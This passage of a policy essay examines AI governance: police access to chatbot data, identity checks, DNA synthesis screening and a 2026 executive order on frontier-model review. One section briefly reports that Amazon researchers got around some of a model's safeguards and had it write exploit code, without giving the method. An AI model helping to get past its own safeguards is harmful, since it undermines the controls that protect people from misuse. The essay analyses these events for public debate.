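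OpenAI (2026) requires a subpoena, court order or similar demand before it gives American police account details such as a name or payment record, and a search warrant or the equivalent before it gives them conversations. Investigators can often issue a subpoena without a judge's approval. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, the company may disclose either kind of data without legal process. It tells users before disclosing their data unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. Police can also have it preserve records for 90 days, and then another 90, so deleting a chat may not keep it from them.

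The underlying statute is the Stored Communications Act, part of the 1986 privacy law that also has a gap for data brokers. Congress wrote it with email and remote storage in mind, and it allows police to obtain some stored content with less than a warrant. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and large providers have generally insisted on one since. The reasoning in *Chatrie* should support the argument that chatbot conversations deserve the same protection. Until the courts or Congress settle the question, users depend partly on company policy.

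Intelligence agencies can also use FISA to demand conversations, and the FBI can use a National Security Letter, which needs no judge, to find out who owns an account. An AI company that received a Section 702 directive would have to hand over a foreign target's conversations.

The companies' published counts of ordinary government requests are still small:

| Company and period | Account details | Conversations | Emergencies |
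|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for conversations rose elevenfold in eighteen months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over data in 62 of 75 cases, affecting 84 accounts, but in only one of ten emergency cases. Anthropic complied with both requests it received for conversations and with seven of the 20 for account details.

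National security demands are much harder to judge, because the government allows companies to report them only in ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic received between 0 and 99 in all of 2024. The table also leaves out cases where a company goes to the police on its own initiative, as OpenAI now says it would have done with the Tumbler Ridge account.

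### Identity checks for everyone

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) described a "near-total absence of identity infrastructure" around frontier AI. Mandatory identity checks would make a ban harder to evade, since the banned user could not simply open another account. They would also make 5,000 fake accounts expensive to create, and would help a developer connect requests that one person had spread across several accounts.

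They would work less well for businesses. *Beyond Training* notes that a cloud company checking who trains models deals with a few large customers and long jobs, whereas a company serving a finished model handles huge numbers of small requests, many from other software. The developer may know which platform sent a question without knowing who typed it, which was part of the difficulty in the biology case.

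One argument for anonymity is that identity checks would deter some people from seeking advice. Someone with a violent partner, an uncertain immigration status or evidence of an employer's fraud may have good reason not to reveal who they are. A database linking identity documents to conversations would also attract both thieves and governments. Police can get account details without a warrant, so identity checks would let them learn a user's name much more easily than they can legally obtain the user's conversations. Skilled criminals can avoid the checks by buying or stealing verified accounts.

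Checks tied to dangerous abilities seem easier to defend than checks on everyone. The cyber programmes already work roughly this way. A person can ask about a divorce without showing ID, but needs to show it to get help writing an exploit from the strongest models. Such checks do little to prevent distillation, because a distiller can learn a great deal from the answers to ordinary questions.

### Open-weight models

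None of these controls reaches a person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. The developer has no log to search or account to close, and the user can retrain the model to remove its refusals. *Beyond Training* adds that outside controls can still work if the user relies on a platform, since a cloud company can check its customers. But a trillion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, which a monitor looking for frontier training runs would ignore because it is so small.

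The effect of the controls therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka looked at general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) and calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Open-weight models may be further behind the closed models that only vetted users can access.

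Epoch estimates that open-weight models in mid-October had roughly the cyber ability of the leading closed models of March or April, around when Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to 40 organisations. The comparison is loose, because Mythos may have been well ahead of the trend, but it suggests that vetting users delays wider access to this level of ability by months rather than years.

A six-month delay is useful in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the restricted model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. It helps less in biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer. Distillation may shorten the delay further, so detecting it matters for security as well as for the developers' profits.

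The short gap between open and closed models also weakens the case for checking everyone's identity. A person with something to hide could avoid the check by using an open model that is a few months behind, while most ordinary users would stay with the closed models and have their names linked to their conversations.

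## Monitoring DNA orders and other biological supplies

A person who gets a virus design from a private copy of an open-weight model still has to make the virus. That takes DNA or RNA, laboratory equipment and skill, and most people would have to buy at least some of the materials. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) adds that an AI-generated design may not work, and nobody can tell until someone builds and tests it.

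Concern about synthetic viruses predates modern AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups then wrote software that DNA companies could use voluntarily to check orders.

Other controls cover pathogen samples, exports and borders. The Federal Select Agent Program restricts certain organisms and toxins, and the Congressional Research Service finds no other federal biosafety rules with enforceable legal penalties. FAS's *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) says that controls on DNA synthesis and exports are the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch, but that they are too weakly enforced. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*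 (Atanda, 2026) reports that US border officers can seize suspect biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. A DNA order is easier to check because it arrives as text, which software can read before anyone makes the molecule.

In June 2026 an open letter asked Congress to require screening and record keeping for DNA orders. The Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise the letter, says in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Support was unusually broad, but the AI companies have an interest in mandatory screening because it puts the work on DNA suppliers and their customers instead of on AI developers.

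### One order, from sequence to shipment

A DNA sequence is written in four letters, each standing for one chemical unit, or nucleotide. Suppose a university laboratory uses a federal grant to order a 1,500-letter gene for a vaccine experiment. A national policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026 will require several checks on this order once the policy is in full force. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes these checks.

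The supplier must put the sequence through a "screener" that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Screening software commonly divides a sequence into overlapping stretches and checks each separately. If the stretches are 50 letters long, this gene contains 1,451 of them. DNA's four letters can form 4^50, or about 10^30, different stretches of that length, so an exact match by chance is practically impossible.

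False alarms happen anyway, because related organisms share genes. The bacterium that causes plague grows and divides using many of the same genes as its harmless relatives. Software that also looks for near matches will catch more altered versions of a dangerous sequence, but it will flag more legitimate orders. A biologist therefore has to look at the match and work out what the sequence does. In this example, the match is real because the sequence encodes a surface protein of a dangerous virus, but a vaccine researcher would need that same sequence.

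The decision now depends on the customer, so the supplier checks that the researcher exists, works at the university and has a plausible use for the gene. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, recommends verifying each recipient of a sequence of concern and recording each transfer.

The supplier ships the gene if the answers are satisfactory; otherwise, it must report its concerns to the authorities. Under the new policy, the screener will also report flagged orders directly to federal agencies such as the FBI. NIST still has to standardise the timing and procedure for these reports. Depending on what it decides, the FBI could receive reports of many orders like this one, which a call to the university would have explained. The supplier must keep its records for at least eight years.

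### What the law requires

Until recently, the American rules relied largely on suppliers to report their own compliance. A framework from April 2024 made screening a condition of federal life-science funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers showed compliance by posting a public statement, Rutgers University told its researchers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the replacement arrived 15 months after his deadline.

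The November policy replaces most of this self-certification with testing. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, and that researchers with federal life-science grants must buy from those suppliers. Researchers who violate the policy can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. A violation can also count against the whole institution.

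But the policy depends on federal grants, so it does not cover a privately funded company or a person working at home. A supplier that sells only to such customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also rewrite the policy without approval from Congress.

Several measures would go further, but few have legal force:

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Main effect |
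|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Phasing in, full force in October 2027 | Federal grant holders must use approved suppliers |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | In a Senate committee | Would bind everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to US customers |
| H.R. 10197 | In a House committee | Would regulate synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029) | Passed the House, in a Senate committee | Would give NIST $5 million a year for standards and research |
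| UK guidance of 2024 | In use, but voluntary | Asks suppliers to screen orders and customers |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposal from the European Commission | Would make screening a legal duty |

The most detailed of the American bills is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules, which would also cover foreign suppliers with American customers. Auditors would place test orders at random intervals. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000, and an individual up to $500,000. The present Congress ends in early January, so any bill it has not passed by then must start again. NTI wants the next Congress to combine the Senate bill with H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in its term.

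The European Commission's proposal has no force until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. ARI reported in January 2026 that the British government would consider its own mandate. An American law might spread screening faster than a treaty could, because foreign companies would have to comply to keep their American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects market access to work roughly this way. She also lists regulatory capture among the risks. Large suppliers already screen and want the law to make their competitors do the same. Such a law would remove an unfair advantage for careless companies, but it could also let the largest suppliers shape rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

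### Split orders and benchtop machines

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomes the November policy but thinks a determined person could still split an order among several suppliers and join the pieces. Each supplier would see only its own piece, which may be too short for the policy to require screening or may look harmless alone. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in the journal *Science*, describes his concern.

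A customer could split an order among several DNA suppliers, much as an AI developer could spread a training run among several cloud companies. In both cases, somebody has to compare the companies' records to detect it. The Senate bill would create a "mechanism" for this, run by either the Commerce Department or an independent organisation. Suppliers would send it information about orders for potential sequences of concern, in a form that protects privacy.

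Deciding how much suppliers would have to report is difficult. If they report only pieces of DNA that already look suspicious, the central record will stay small but miss pieces that seem harmless. To catch those, suppliers would have to report far more orders, including the short strands that laboratories constantly buy for routine work such as diagnostic tests. The most effective version of the mechanism would therefore record the daily work of almost every molecular biology laboratory.

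A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so there is no DNA order for anyone to inspect. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. The new policy goes further and requires a verified screener to authorise each job before the machine runs it. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST must check. This brings the monitoring into the laboratory, where it can produce a record of every sequence the machine makes.

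The requirement applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, worries about the many older ones already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these older machines but does not require it. She adds that biologists can alter organisms in many ways without making DNA from scratch, and none of those methods would produce an order to screen.

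### Who could run the screening

DNA companies already screen orders themselves. In 2009 a group of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and adopted a common protocol for checking sequences and customers, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. IGSC members know their products and customers well, and Rutgers strongly recommends that its researchers buy from them. But the consortium has no power over companies that don't join, and its members lose sales whenever they turn a customer away.

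The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva that grew out of NTI's work, offers free screening software called the Common Mechanism. Suppliers can run it on their own computers, so they don't have to send orders to anyone else. The code is open for experts to inspect and improve. But suppliers must keep the software and its databases up to date, and they need staff to judge the matches.

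SecureDNA, a non-profit that Esvelt co-founded, runs a central service instead. Central screening makes it easier to add a newly discovered threat for every supplier at once, but it would normally require them to hand over their customers' sequences. SecureDNA avoids this with cryptography. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The supplier's software divides the order into short stretches and turns each one into a number.
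2. It disguises each number using a random value that it keeps secret.
3. Separate "key servers", each holding part of a secret key, transform the disguised number and send it back.
4. The supplier's software removes its disguise, leaving a code that depends only on the DNA and the secret key.
5. A database holds codes that SecureDNA has made from dangerous sequences with the same key. If the supplier's code is among them, the order is a match.

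An example with small numbers shows how the supplier can remove the disguise and still get the right result. Suppose a stretch of DNA becomes the number 4, the supplier's random value is 7 and the secret key is 3. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The supplier computes 4^7, which leaves 8, and sends that to the key servers. They compute 8^3, which leaves 6, and return it. For these numbers, raising to the power of 8 undoes the earlier power of 7, so the supplier computes 6^8, which leaves 18. Applying the key directly to the original number gives the same result, because 4^3 is 64, which also leaves 18. The supplier gets this result without showing the key servers the 4 or learning the secret key. The real system uses numbers so large that nobody could practically work backwards.

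The design also protects the list of dangerous sequences, since a thief who copied the database would get only codes. Its privacy protection is limited, however, because the supplier still sees the whole order, which it needs to make the DNA, and the database operator learns when an order matches. If that operator also controlled enough of the key servers, it could test guesses about the other orders. Privacy therefore depends partly on keeping the database and the key servers under separate control.

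The government could also screen DNA orders itself. For now it has chosen to set the standards and test other people's screeners, so it receives only the sequences in flagged orders that go to the FBI.

### How well screening performs

In a 2023 test approved by the FBI, Esvelt's group tried to buy disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the pieces. ARI reports that, in more recent tests, several American companies were willing to send fragments of restricted viruses to home addresses without asking questions. These results show that voluntary screening guaranteed little. They are weaker evidence about the new policy because NIST did not test the companies at the time.

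Screening software is improving. A Microsoft-led study in *Science* in 2025 found that AI could redesign harmful proteins in ways that some screening programs missed. The study led to updates of those programs. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports that two of four updated tools reliably detected even short fragments of redesigned proteins, and that upgrades improved the other two. These results don't measure how many harmless orders the programs flag or what a company does after a match.

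*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 per cent screened, and 90 per cent of those did it well, 72 per cent of suppliers would stop a dangerous order, and someone who chose a supplier at random would have a 28 per cent chance of success. If a refusal had no other consequence, that person could try elsewhere, and the chance that at least one of five suppliers would ship the order would be 1 − 0.72^5, or about 81 per cent. If the first refusal led to an investigation, the chance would stay near 28 per cent. Reporting therefore matters about as much as detection, but it also involves giving customers' names to the police.

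### Cost, delay and secrecy

Esvelt expects the November policy to create a lot of work for university biosafety officers. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much in so little time. The $5 million a year in H.R. 3029 would help if the Senate passed the bill.

A supplier's screening costs depend mainly on how many orders need human review. Suppose a company fills 1,000 orders a day, its software flags 2 per cent of them, and a biologist who costs $100 an hour spends half an hour on each flagged order. The reviews would cost $1,000 a day, or $1 per order filled. That is a small share of the price of a long gene, which can easily exceed $100, but a larger share of the price of a short strand that sells for a few dollars. Free software reduces the other costs of screening.

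The wait also varies between laboratories, which an average doesn't show. A laboratory that studies yeast might never have an order flagged, while one that develops vaccines against dangerous viruses might have one flagged every week, including during an outbreak. To reduce delays, the Senate bill would let suppliers offer faster review to institutions with a good record and would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. These measures would help established universities most, because a new company or an independent biologist has no record to show and could face longer delays for the same sequence.

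Publishing everything the government knows about dangerous sequences could help the people it wants to stop, but if it keeps part of the list secret, a researcher may be unable to find out why a supplier refused an order or to show that the list is wrong. The Senate bill would let the public recommend sequences for the list, but it does not give customers a right to appeal when their orders are refused.

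Sentinel Bio also wants enough uncertainty about suppliers' performance that nobody can easily pick out the weak ones. That makes sense as a defence, but it conflicts with holding suppliers publicly to account. For example, honest researchers need the government's planned list of approved suppliers in order to follow the rules, but the list would also show everyone which companies aren't on it. Some uncertainty would remain, because an unlisted company might still screen its orders.

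### What a record of orders would reveal

Supply monitoring intrudes less on ordinary life than the preventive policing Bostrom described. Most people never order DNA, and an order doesn't reveal the buyer's religion, marriage or politics. It usually doesn't contain the buyer's genetic information either, although a personalised cancer vaccine contains sequences from one patient's tumour. Screening software can also pass most orders without a person reading them.

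A year of a company's DNA orders might show which disease it was working on, which approach it had dropped and what it was about to patent. A central record of orders would put many competitors' secrets in one place. It would also show which laboratories work with the most dangerous pathogens, which would be useful to a thief or a hostile intelligence service.

The government might also want to use the records. In July 2026 the White House issued a separate policy to stop certain high-risk research, including some experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. An agency enforcing that policy would find it useful to know who had ordered parts of which virus. This would be function creep, the use of a monitoring system for a purpose other than the one that justified it, though some people would welcome it. Scientists who had accepted screening as a defence against terrorists would find their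 own funders using it to investigate them.

The Senate bill would exempt customers' information in the split-order mechanism from public records requests, which would keep it from competitors and journalists. But the bill would not limit how long the mechanism could store the information or stop the Commerce Department from sharing it with other agencies. Investigators could probably obtain many of a supplier's records with a subpoena, because *Chatrie* concerned a person's movements and a court might not extend it to a company's purchases.

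One strong argument for record keeping, made in the June open letter, is that records would let investigators trace a threat to its source. Screening can stop only what the software recognises, and a record might identify who made something it missed. But this works only if suppliers also keep records of orders that looked harmless, which are nearly all of them.

Tracing does not require the government to hold those orders in advance. Each supplier could keep its own, and investigators could ask every supplier about one sequence after an outbreak or a credible threat. That would be slower than searching a single database, and it would fail if a supplier had lost its records or was in a country that would not cooperate. It also would not detect split orders before the DNA left the suppliers, and detecting them is the main reason for creating a central record.

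## Giving the power to the executive and its security agencies

Records of chips, users and DNA orders protect people only if someone decides that they show a danger and acts on it. In 2026, the President and the agencies under him took on that role for frontier models in the United States, mostly without new law.

Security agencies have information about attackers that they cannot safely share with a company's auditor. If the NSA has watched a foreign group trying to break into power stations, it can judge whether a new model would give that group a capability it lacks. The agencies can also act within hours, whereas a regulator that must propose a rule and collect comments may need months. They already hold legal powers over exports and national security, so they do not have to wait for Congress, which has not yet passed any of the bills to regulate frontier AI.

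The executive and its security agencies are also fairly familiar with this kind of work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares early review of AI models to existing controls on lasers, sensors and aircraft electronics, which have both civilian and military uses. It adds that early review may reveal ways to abuse a model before its public release. The Center for American Progress is a harsh critic of the Trump administration, but its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the executive may need to act against a dangerous model, and that another administration might have done what this one did in June.

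### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Under its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a model would go through these steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, with other agencies, develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
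3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

This threshold depends on what a model can do, so it could cover an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. But a developer cannot look up its model's score on a classified test, whereas it can estimate training compute in advance. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify under the order's text.

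The 30-day review comes before the release to partners, and the order doesn't limit how long partners may have access before the public does. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months in cybersecurity, the review takes up a sixth of the time most defenders have before attackers can download a similar model.

Formally, the developer's participation is voluntary. Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves any authority other laws give each department. The order therefore never ruled out using export law to stop a release.

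### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies 60 days to turn this outline into a working framework, and they finished it around 1 August. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from Axios reports based on unnamed sources. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), filed in the non-profit's lawsuit to obtain the document, summarises these reports. By these accounts, the framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company restricts its own employees' use of it. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review.

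The framework reportedly leaves out open models. That may be realistic, since nobody can recall a downloaded model, but it means the government would review only the models over which developers have the most control.

On 4 August the White House went through its AI model evaluation framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, but it did not plan to show the framework to the public (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). An unnamed official told Axios that the framework was unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

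Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Two weeks later the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the government had handed over 132 pages, which he thought revealed the framework only "very partly". According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration then declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models it covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments. The framework appears to have stayed unpublished into December.

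### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and nearly two months before the framework existed. As with the later 5.1 versions, Fable was for general use and Mythos went only to a few trusted partners. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who said the government had made clear that this release would be the order's first test case.

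Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. On 12 June officials telephoned Anthropic. According to a source close to the company, they asked it to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes and gave no details. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

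The government and Anthropic disagree about almost everything that led to the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's version, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts with the company's. A senior official added to the government's version in comments to Fox Business. Anthropic's version comes from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and from Fox's source close to the company.

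| Point in dispute | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The bypass | Could produce a working "cyber weapon" | Found a few minor flaws that were already known |
| The company's response | Refused to fix or withdraw Fable | Never refused, and received no details |
| The controls | A last resort after the company's "recklessness" | Probably a misunderstanding, and no reason for a recall |

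Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported tests in which less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. If these results are right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and Fox Business gave a far more serious account, in which Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos. The Commerce Department's letter contained no technical findings that might show which account was right.

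The department let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the terms set out in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

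Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, help from its own staff and a "significant" amount of computing power. Fable returned on 1 July.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. These letters take effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes that the department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China but had never applied export controls to the use of an AI model.

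After Bloomberg published the letter, the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the two provisions the letter cited. One covers military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied to citizens of every foreign country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

The harder question is what Anthropic was exporting. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Giving a French engineer a copy of Fable's parameters would probably be a release, but a French student in Boston who asks Fable a question sees only the answer. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do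 not cover.

The government could reply that distillation blurs this line, because a rival with enough of a model's answers can copy its abilities. The *Harvard Law Review* essay casts doubt on this argument, because the deemed-export rule exempts the machine-readable form of ordinary software even though a skilled person can slowly reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they help people build tools for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify cutting off every foreigner only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch such answers.

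Rozenshtein still found the department's authority "facially plausible". But in January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The executive's claim that it already has the necessary powers is therefore strong for a model's parameters but much weaker for access to a finished model. There is similar doubt about the Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips.

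### Why lawyers speak of de facto licensing

A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. Anthropic needed one in this ordinary sense for 18 days, because the Commerce Department's letter required it. "De facto licensing" refers to what happened to companies that received no such letter.

On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that he had planned an open launch and that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model generally the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that when Fable came back, Lutnick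 wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, which is how an official describes a permit.

The criticism comes from both left and right. The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technology, describes the order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". According to Just Security, lawfully creating an openly mandatory system would have required the President to invoke an existing statute, which the order does not do, or get Congress to pass a new one.

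OpenAI delayed its general release by 13 days, which suggests it was under pressure but doesn't show how much. On 26 June nobody knew when Anthropic's controls would end, so even a modest risk of a shutdown much longer than Anthropic's eventual 18 days could have justified the delay. If OpenAI had expected a refusal to bring an 18-day shutdown and cared only about lost time, waiting would have made sense only if it thought a shutdown at least 72 per cent likely (13 divided by 18). OpenAI may also have shared the government's concerns or wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer.

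If a developer declined the review, released a model that the NSA considered covered, and suffered no penalty, that would show more clearly that the system is voluntary in practice. No such case has become public. Companies may be afraid to try, or most of them may be content to cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving the government early access to models since 2024, long before anyone threatened them with export controls.

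### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department, did most of that earlier testing. Under agreements with the department's standards agency, NIST, it received major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued that other developers could share models with CAISI a few weeks before release, with no new legal powers. CAISI was the closest the United States had to a neutral, technical examiner, though the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not make its testing transparent to the public.

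The June order gave the central decision to the NSA instead. The agencies must consult NIST's director, among other officials, but the order does not mention CAISI. Around the same time, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

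CAISI's researchers kept testing Fable's safeguards, examining them before and after the June changes, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public knows this only because Anthropic reported it. When an examiner cannot publish its findings, the company it examines can choose which ones to announce.

The unit has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). So some technical work still reaches the public, at least through partners.

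The centre's independence looks weaker. In November the Associated Press reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The White House may want easy access to the centre's expertise, especially now that the Director of National Intelligence is to run a separate task force on AI. But answering informally to political staff will make it harder for testers to report results those staff dislike, and for members of Congress to learn who gave the testers an instruction.

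### How the case for the executive holds up

The June directive confirms that the executive can act quickly, but it gives less support to the claim that the agencies have special knowledge. The warning came from Amazon, a private company, though NSA reviewers also raised concerns, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). The directive was also blunt. It removed the models from American defenders as well as foreign attackers, and more than 100 security researchers protested that it was hampering legitimate work. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign employees could lock out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

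Secrecy is partly justified because, if the government published its cyber tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worried the NSA. These reasons do not apply to the procedure, including who makes the decision, how long it takes and what a company can do if it disagrees. The order classifies only the testing process, and the administration itself says the framework is not classified. The official's remark that the White House need not broadcast everything gives no reason for keeping the procedure secret.

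Courts offer limited protection. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government, and a company that agrees to a request, as OpenAI did, has no binding directive to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the statute normally used to sue federal agencies, so a company would have to argue that the Commerce Department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. Those arguments can succeed, but litigation is slow compared with the life of a frontier model. One company, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June over the loss of Fable, and the department withdrew the controls a week later.

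The evidence of unequal treatment is mixed. When the directive arrived, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities, and Anthropic maintained that GPT-5.5 could do everything in the report. But within two weeks officials had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which weakens the claim that they were targeting only Anthropic. It is easier to show that some companies knew more about the rules than others. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the August preview. A start-up planning a closed model would not know the standard it had to meet, while its largest competitors would.

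Choosing the "trusted partners" could create another kind of favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the government does not publish the list of partners, so it would be hard to find out if it had.

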